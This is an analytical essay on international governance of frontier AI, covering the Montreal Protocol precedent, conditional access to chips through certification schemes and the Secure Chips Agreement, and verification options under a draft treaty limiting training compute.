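States have overcome collective action problems before, so the sceptics also need to explain why they would not do so with AI. Chesterman argues that global processes handle such problems badly. He usually cites climate change, where action is still difficult even though the scientific consensus is fairly clear. Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017, but progress has been halting at best. Chesterman observes that the more able states were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even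 non-binding commitments. If frontier AI follows that pattern, the countries whose consent matters most will be the least willing to give it.

In his view, major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable disaster that would make its dangers obvious to everyone.

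Chesterman himself names the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration and insulation that destroy the ozone layer. In May 1985 the journal Nature published the discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica. According to the National Security Archive (2024), formal negotiations began in December 1986, states signed the protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

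Sources disagree about whether the ozone hole counts as a crisis. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits its discovery with spurring governments to move from research to controls. But in testimony to the US Senate, Richard Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, described the protocol as preventive action against "speculative future dangers", based on theory rather than proven facts. Scientists did not prove that CFCs were causing the hole until March 1988, six months after the signing, which supports him on the lack of proof. There was also little public panic. Dialogue Earth reports that ozone depletion ranked fourteenth in an American poll on environmental problems that winter.

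The Montreal Protocol refutes the claim that states act together only after a catastrophe, since an alarming discovery was enough. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* lists clear stakes, accessible substitutes and a limited number of parties. Frontier AI also has few producers, but there is no harmless substitute for a more capable model. The chemical company DuPont came to support controls once it was well placed to sell replacements for CFCs, and AI developers could also come to support controls that benefit them. Chesterman suspects that the largest developers call for regulation partly because rules that suit them would strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. He reasonably treats this as a reason for distrust, but similar self-interest helped make the ozone treaty possible.

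A catastrophe would not guarantee lasting rules either. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international banking standards. But COVID-19, which killed more than 7 million people by the official count, led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic. Chatham House concludes from its case studies that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all the major powers alike, its causes are clear, capable institutions already exist and someone has the authority to act quickly. An AI accident that the United States or China could blame on a company from the other country would not meet the first condition.

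Chatham House also finds that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. This is a problem for anyone who would wait for a disaster before building institutions, since even after Hiroshima the IAEA took twelve years to open.

### What the sceptics concede

Chesterman thinks states can still regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on companies, and he accepts that American export controls have limited other countries' access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The government had the power to impose these controls, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

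States can also act against the companies themselves. China's campaign against its technology industry from 2020 to 2023 cut share values by trillions of dollars and, in Chesterman's account, split Alibaba into six entities. He also cites the East India Company, which Britain dissolved after the Indian Rebellion of 1857, transferring its territories and army to the Crown. He thinks a government could conceivably take over AI companies in the same way one day, but sees no appetite for such a confrontation now.

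Given these concessions, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. If a state can break up a company, it can also make that company submit to safety tests. States hold back because they judge the drawbacks too great, and that judgement can change without a disaster. Chesterman notes that cybersecurity concerns after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model were beginning to shift American thinking in mid-2026. Those concerns led to the voluntary early-access scheme of June 2026.

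### "Cannot" and "not in time"

Sceptics often move between claiming that institutions built on state consent cannot regulate AI companies at all and claiming that they could, but will not do so before serious harm occurs. Chatham House comes close to the first, stronger claim when it calls cooperation "near impossible", but elsewhere it describes coordinated governance as merely unlikely.

It is wrong to say in general that institutions built on state consent cannot regulate AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention rests on state consent, and its inspectors visit private factories. However, no international institution can regulate a frontier developer against the determined opposition of the government that controls it. For most leading developers that government is the United States or China, so the obstacle is the policy of two states rather than anything inherent in international law. Chesterman's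 own 2021 proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA also conflicts with the general claim, because the agency would have been pointless if such bodies could never work.

The weaker claim, that institutions may be too slow, is much harder to dismiss. *Silicon Sovereigns* ends by warning that institutions that might have prevented the first AI emergency may come too late even for the second. The pace of past treaties supports this concern. Even the Montreal Protocol, a model of quick diplomacy, took 25 months from the start of formal talks to entry into force, a long time in frontier AI.

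How much this delay matters depends partly on what states prepare in advance. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* recounts that states adopted a framework treaty on ozone in Vienna on 22 March 1985, two months before the news of the ozone hole. The treaty required no cuts in CFCs, which disappointed many people at the time, but it committed states to cooperate on future controls. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force and which China has not signed.

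## The case for making access to chips and markets conditional

Supporters of conditional access think the states that supply advanced chips could provide the penalties that existing AI bodies lack. These states now use export controls mainly to deny chips to rivals. They could instead offer chips to every country that regulates frontier AI to an agreed standard and withhold them from the rest.

Conditional access would not remove the need for state consent. A country could still reject the standard, but it would lose access to chips and markets. That loss is meant to serve as a penalty for light rules. In the invented game between countries A and B, such a penalty was enough to make both countries choose strict rules.

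### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), two of whose 12 authors worked at Microsoft, sets out the most detailed version. It proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international body examines a state's laws and enforcement and decides whether they meet an agreed standard. The proposed International AI Organization would assess whether the United States and China regulate companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba properly, rather than license the companies itself.

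First, states with advanced AI industries set up regulators under national law and agree on minimum rules. Under the standard Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power (for example, 10²⁴ operations). The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on good security and a record of compliance. Large data centres would need licences too, and could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. A developer that ignored the regulator would therefore struggle to find anywhere to train its model.

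The organization then audits each state, much as international bodies already audit aviation safety and controls on money laundering. The state must both pass a law and show that it can enforce it. A small country without technical staff could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still impose any penalties itself.

Trade rules would give the certificate its value. Certified states would allow the sale of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain had a certificate. They would also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. A certificate would not guarantee access to these inputs, since exporting governments could still block exports for other reasons.

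To get a certificate, a state would also have to write these trade rules into its own law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Here the bans would apply by default once a country lost its certificate, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that states would find this version harder to launch than one with optional bans. They also warn that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

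The main reason for certifying states is secrecy. An international inspector with full access to the best American models could pass training methods to a rival country. Under certification, American officials would examine American companies, and the organization would review the officials' work. The organization would then depend heavily on what national regulators chose to tell it.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

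*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making only access to chips conditional, with a division of labour copied from nuclear control. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor whether states follow them, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

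Belfield argues that the agreement needs only five suppliers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In return for giving up some sales, they would know that developers abroad faced rules like those at home. They would also prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. An importing state could keep buying the newest chips if it regulated frontier developers and kept track of the chips it had. A state that failed the assessment could try again later.

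The plan builds on the controls that the United States imposed on advanced chips in October 2022. In the first phase, suppliers give every such chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. In the second, auditors check samples of chips, and the last recorded holder is responsible for any that are missing. Later chips would contain hardware that confirms their location or disables them without regular approval. Suppliers make access to chips depend on the agency's safeguards only in the final phase.

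The plan is practical because every phase before the last would help suppliers enforce the controls they already have, so they could begin without committing to the rest. But this also means they could take the steps that suit them and stop before the last phase, which would require them to regulate frontier AI.

Belfield thinks the threat to withhold chips would remain effective because stockpiles go out of date within a few years, or even months. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced that need.

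### How an importing country might decide

A hypothetical country has cheap electricity but no chip industry. With a full supply of new chips, its data centres would earn $1,000 million a year from ordinary business and another $200 million from foreign developers trying to avoid strict rules at home. If the country regulates, it loses those developers and spends $100 million on enforcement, which leaves $900 million. Without a conditional regime, it earns $1,200 million by staying lax, so it has no financial reason to regulate.

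Suppose suppliers withhold chips from a country outside the regime. The country can replace some of them with older models, smuggled chips or chips from other makers, and its income falls in proportion to what it cannot replace. The last column adds a ban by certified states on AI services from uncertified ones, and assumes half of the country's sales go to certified states. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

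| Share of chips the country can replace | Joins | Stays out, chips withheld | Stays out, chips withheld and services banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| Three quarters | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| All | 900 | 1,200 | 600 |

If suppliers only withhold chips, the country joins as long as it can replace less than three quarters of them. With the import ban as well, it joins even if it can replace them all, because it would lose half its customers by staying out. Market access can therefore make up for leaky chip controls if certified states buy enough, which in this example means more than a quarter of the country's sales.

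The table also assumes that a country that joins is sure to get its chips. Suppose instead that suppliers might refuse to sell to it even if it has a certificate, and that it could replace half of the chips. If they refused, it would keep half of its ordinary business and bear the full cost of regulation, which would leave it with $400 million. It would have had $600 million if it had stayed out and faced no import ban. Joining then pays only if the chance of getting the chips is above 40 per cent.

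Importers have reason to doubt American promises. The AI Diffusion Rule, which dated from the Biden administration, also covered model weights and was never enforced, would have let buyers in many countries import up to 50,000 advanced chips per country without special approval as trusted users. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a country could double that limit if its government reached an agreement with Washington. The Trump administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. In early 2026 officials drafted a replacement that would have tied the largest orders to investment in the United States, but withdrew it within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A government that had negotiated an agreement to double its limit under the first rule would have gained nothing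 from it.

### Trade conditions in the nuclear and ozone treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model for Belfield's agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that checks whether civilian nuclear material is going into weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article III lets parties supply nuclear material, and equipment made specially for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards.

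The nuclear bargain is a poor model for frontier AI in one respect. Trager and colleagues point out that the treaty's inspections verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. A similar arrangement for AI would check Brazil and the United Arab Emirates but not the United States.

The nuclear powers also had a common interest in the treaty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

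The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent because the countries that made ozone-destroying chemicals had to cut their own production too. Under Article 4, parties stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of its entry into force, and an amendment made them stop exports to those countries from 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The parties could exempt a country outside the treaty from the import bans if they found that it was following the rules anyway. Jurisdictional certification would likewise depend on how a country behaved.

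Every UN member eventually joined, but the trade rules were only one reason. Substitutes for CFCs made joining easier, and rich countries paid much of the cost of switching in poorer ones. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That finding supports the general idea of conditional access, although governments may be more willing to accept such penalties on subjects where they already agree.

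The ozone treaty also shows the limits of import bans. Its parties considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues want certified states to require that any AI used in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction, though they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their proposal raises the same difficulty as the CFC ban, because if a carmaker used an uncertified open-weight model to write some of its software, nothing in the finished car would reveal it. States could more easily ban the sale of access to uncertified models, but they probably couldn't enforce more than that.

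### Is Pax Silica a start?

The United States launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, in December 2025 with a few partners, including Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands had joined by the summer of 2026, and so had Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The group then included all five suppliers that Belfield's agreement would need. If they wanted to make access to chips conditional on safety rules, they would already have a place to discuss it.

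So far they have used it for other purposes. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to cooperate on investment, minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and to try to give trusted partners access to new technology. They call for "trustworthy systems" but set no safety standard or tests. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the text as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, presented it at the Hudson Institute as part of a race to make American-led systems the global default. At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* favouring a "pro-growth regulatory environment".

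On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners went further with the San Francisco Declaration, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and proposes working groups on five subjects, including security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Its definition of sensitive technology covers items whose misuse could endanger national security, so a working group could take up dangerous models. But most of the text concerns theft, hostile control and disruption by outsiders, and the signatories accepted no duties over what their own companies build. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the ten, although News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Dutch were expected to sign the following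 week.

Signing did not bring easier access to chips either. The next day BIS released a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had just signed, with exceptions for some buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule will disrupt the business of many chip designers in Israel, another signatory. A conditional regime would give members chips because they had met its conditions, but members of Pax Silica, a supply-chain alliance, cannot currently count on getting them.

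American export licences come closer to what Trager and Belfield have in mind. To get chips from Nvidia and Cerebras, the United Arab Emirates had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The United States can evidently attach conditions to chip exports and threaten to close its market. But it has used these powers to attract investment and to keep computing power from China, and neither condition obliges a buyer's government to regulate frontier AI.

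### Suppliers would have to regulate their own companies

If a regime assessed every state, the United States would fail the standard that Trager and colleagues sketch, because it has ruled out mandatory licences for frontier models. Certified states would then have to stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to American companies and stop buying American AI services.

Taiwan and the Netherlands could do great damage to the American AI industry by withholding chips and lithography machines, but it is hard to imagine them doing so. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, as Belfield observes when considering whether allies could build frontier AI without it. The United States, as the largest supplier, would therefore be almost immune to the penalty that everyone else faced.

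Trager and colleagues partly avoid the problem by assuming that the leading states will regulate first. In 2023 they thought national systems combining licences with legal liability were likely to emerge in the coming years. If the United States did adopt strict rules, it would have good reason to want other countries to adopt them too, since its companies would otherwise lose business to less regulated competitors. Conditional access could then spread American rules and make them harder to abandon, but it offers very little leverage for getting the United States to adopt them in the first place.

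The founders could choose a standard that the United States already meets, such as voluntary testing before release. This would be easier to launch, but importing countries would have to accept audits and pay for regulators in order to match a country that requires very little of its own developers.

### Would excluded states see a cartel?

China already objects to Pax Silica on these grounds. VOA reported that after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Some of the nuclear scholars in Hatz's review similarly argue that any club of technologically advanced states may deepen the divide between countries that have a technology and those that do not. Belfield expects large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the conditions too.

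Supporters can answer that a cartel limits supply for its members' profit, whereas members of a certification regime would sell to any country that met published criteria. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier developers both seats on the organization's board and help with monitoring. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also discusses, would add a commitment to share the benefits of AI widely.

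These assurances are worth little if suppliers use the same controls for commercial gain. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, in The Indian Express, reports that American officials considered tying large chip orders to investment in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, warned that the licence requirements were broad enough to suggest that the United States wanted bargaining power over allies. Favouritism could also weaken the legal case for an import ban. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law permits restrictions that protect essential security, as well as those that protect life or health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. An importing state would find it harder to defend a ban on safety grounds if the ban exempted friendly countries that had failed the same audit.

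Countries that expect to stay outside also have a reason to develop their own chips or buy from a supplier that sets fewer conditions. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create this incentive. That is true of China, but much less true of countries that can now buy American chips with a licence. In the worked example, every new source of chips raises the share that a country can replace and makes that country less likely to join.

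Belfield also argues that China would be better off under the agreement than under current controls, because it could regain access to advanced chips by proving that it followed the safeguards. But Belfield thinks the agency that judges compliance would most likely consist of American allies, without China. Beijing would have to open its AI industry to that agency and then trust Washington to approve chip sales.

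## The case for a new treaty body with powers to inspect

Conditional access to chips works only if someone can check whether a country's companies are following the rules. Existing bodies rely on what governments report and what developers agree to show them. Supporters of a new treaty body want it to have a legal right to enter data centres, examine training runs and report what it finds.

The case for a treaty body with powers to inspect rests on mistrust between states. In the hypothetical game between countries A and B, the penalty for light rules has no effect if nobody notices the breach. If the US government suspects Alibaba of training a banned model, it has to rely on its spies and on what the company publishes, and China is in the same position with OpenAI. Verification, which means checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, would give both governments better evidence and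 a reason to keep their own promises.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that power is moving from states to a few companies and people. He said the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for this (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

### What governments have asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for a new institution at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access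 to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the text describes a weaker body. The IAEA carries out inspections itself, whereas this body would only "enable" verification, and it would respond to a dangerous new model by holding a meeting. The signatories also directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies, although only a government can make testing mandatory.

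The call sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Of the five chip suppliers that Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would need, only the Netherlands signed at the launch. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the call, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

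A few days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes a framework convention as a broad treaty that lays down principles and sets up institutions for later action. States have used this design for both ozone and climate, but the ozone framework led to binding cuts much faster than the 1992 climate framework, whose Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in 2005.

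CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported that Balakrishnan also suggested an AI institution with some of the functions that the International Telecommunication Union has in technical standards and the IAEA has in verification. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted states to start with comparable tests and a quick way to report serious incidents across borders.

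*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, had already proposed a similar treaty. It argues that some risks, such as the loss of human control over autonomous systems, cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its own citizens without help from others. That is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show whether cooperation needs inspectors.

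At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By the end of the day he was asking them to "begin discussions" on it. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would not be "uniform global regulation". Interviewed by Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill listed common terminology, comparable evaluations, shared information about serious incidents and near misses, and safeguards that outsiders could verify.

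The summit's closing statement was a political appeal without firm funding, and there was no evidence of any commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the one-year goal. Governments can take it up at the UN dialogue in May 2027, a Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The United States opposes any global governance of AI, while China says it favours a framework within the UN, The Irish Times reported.

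None of these official proposals would yet give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Researchers have proposed much stronger oversight than governments have. Belfield's agency would monitor whether states follow its safeguards, and the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would audit national regulators. Under a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, inspectors would visit training sites.

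*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would track chips and check how their owners use them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the treaty's numerical limits immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the council's approval. This would avoid the slow amendment procedures of ordinary treaties.

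The limits in MIRI's draft apply to the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers could train new models with up to 10²² calculations without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Trager and colleagues had suggested 10²⁴ as a threshold for licensing rather than a ban. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

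The treaty would set a very strict limit on training. Nobody could train a new general-purpose model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

The draft limits compute, whereas the Norwegian and Finnish call refers to capability thresholds. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that states need to stop before anyone trains one that is. An inspector can count chips and estimate operations before a run begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The weakness of a compute limit is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do.

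To make the limits enforceable, the draft would ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft gives an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. If chips run at half that speed, the time needed to reach each limit is:

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | 10²² operations (approval needed above this) | 10²³ operations (limit for post-training) | 10²⁴ operations (limit for new models) |
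|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 34 minutes | 6 hours |

Scher and colleagues expect the size limit to make illegal training on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. That is true for a new model, since few people would run a secret project for four years to produce something less capable than models already on the market. It is less convincing for post-training, because someone with 16 chips and a published open-weight model could reach the legal limit in five months and then keep training past it. A large data centre could break every limit within a working day, so inspectors who arrived a week later could only establish what had happened.

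### Finding the chips

Verification would start with a register of new chips, like the one in Belfield's plan. The technology for this exists, but there is no legal duty to report.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They reject a voluntary register because Washington would assume that Beijing was hiding chips, and vice versa. They add that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. If inspectors found 99.5 per cent of the world's chips in a world with 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 100,000 could still train an illegal model in six hours if they were all in one place.

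A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they need up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling plant and detect the heat, and grid operators can see the demand. But a thousand chips draw less than a megawatt, which would not stand out in an ordinary industrial building. Satellites also cannot distinguish an AI data centre from one that stores video, or show what the chips are calculating.

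On-site inspectors can answer more of these questions. They can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and trace the cables that connect machines. Cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved equipment between visits. Inspectors can do all this today if a government lets them in.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which one party asks for a visit to a site it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the same power, but no state used it in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation strains diplomatic relations, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Under the chemical treaty, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. As written, MIRI's draft requires the council to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently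 block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's own intelligence services to make up for this, which brings back some of the mistrust that inspectors were supposed to reduce.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where the chips are is only half of the task, because the same chip can run a legal chatbot in the morning and train an illegal model in the afternoon. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the draft sets out these steps:

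1. The government reports the run to the technical body before it begins, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only training methods from an approved list. Both must agree in writing before the run starts.
3. The technical body can monitor the run and ask for copies of the model as it develops.
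4. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause.

Staff could do most of the inspection work with existing tools, but it would expose a developer's secrets. The draft treaty lets inspectors see data only under supervision and bars them from removing data or storage devices. Yet the technical body could demand the finished model, which is often the most valuable thing a developer has. The damage would be limited because the treaty allows only small models. A treaty that allowed frontier training would put far more valuable secrets within a rival's reach.

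Inspectors also need to check that the training run they approved is the one that took place. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save a model's weights at intervals, along with the data and code used in between, while the chips keep a digital fingerprint of the weights so that nobody can swap them later. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on trusted hardware and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, checking 60 intervals will catch at least one false one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent.

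This method still needs research. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the repeated calculation rarely matches exactly, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within the margin that inspectors allow. The audit also does not cover chips that the developer left out of the records.

Another approach is to monitor chips continuously to determine whether they are training a model or running one. Chips training a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, and a device on the network could detect the pattern. Reinforcement learning has made the distinction less clear, because a model trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like ordinary use, and learns from the ones that score well.

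Remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message about the software it is running, would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues consider the technology too immature to rely on. An owner could also refuse to install the necessary update on chips that inspectors cannot find. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have physical access from the start while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. They cite a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and others that describes six layers of verification, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff. Several independent layers would be harder to fool than one, but engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment.

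People may be the best source of information about secret research, which needs few chips and leaves little that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover many of them. Whistleblowers would need protection from governments that might treat them as traitors, and a treaty body has no police to protect them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

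| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each new chip | Possible now, but weak for chips already sold |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared data centres | In use for other purposes; misses small sites |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and how they connect | Possible now, with the government's consent |
| Review of code and data | Whether a planned run follows the rules | Possible now, at a cost to secrecy |
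| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the developer's records are true | Needs research |
| Monitors on chips or networks | What chips do between visits | Needs research and new hardware |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Possible now, if witnesses have protection |

With today's methods, a treaty body could probably detect a large undeclared data centre, but it could not be confident about what a declared one was doing unless inspectors were there all the time.

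### How far the nuclear comparison holds

IAEA safeguards are mainly a system of accounting for plutonium and uranium. A country declares how much nuclear material it has at each site and reports what arrives and leaves. Inspectors then measure the stock. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 50, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 81, they have to explain a gap of 9 kilograms, which would be serious because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

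Supporters of an IAEA for AI are right that inspectors would have something to count, because the same calculation works for chips. A company's opening stock plus purchases, minus sales and scrapped chips, should equal what inspectors find. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, since they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas some plutonium always sticks to the inside of pipes.

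Inspectors would be counting chips, but the danger comes from how people use them. To make a bomb, a country has to remove fissile material from civilian use and turn it into a weapon, which takes time and leaves material missing from its inventory. Training an illegal model uses up no chips, so a company's inventory would still match its records. Inspectors also cannot show that every copy of the finished model has been deleted.

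This also leaves inspectors with much less time to detect a violation. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the draft's limit for new models in six hours. AI inspectors would therefore need to monitor large data centres constantly, whereas nuclear inspectors can visit most sites periodically.

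The nuclear system also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had run it partly at sites it had never declared, and the IAEA had mostly been checking declared material. In 1997 the agency's members approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but each country had to accept it separately. A new AI body could ask for such access from the beginning, though states could refuse.

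Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most people still consider the treaty a success because so few countries got the bomb. MIRI's researchers cannot use that standard, because they believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who thinks the main dangers are cyberattacks or biological weapons could accept a system that caught most violations, and would have more confidence in existing methods, if a single breach were less likely to end in disaster.

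Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft treaty would put the two leading powers under inspection, so the American and Soviet arms control treaties are a closer precedent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let each superpower's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. Taiwan is another useful precedent. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

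Another, less encouraging precedent in the draft is the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap much like a limit on training. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, mainly because the two governments could not agree on how to measure the size of each other's explosions, even though they already had the equipment to detect them. An AI treaty would need agreement on methods that engineers are still inventing.

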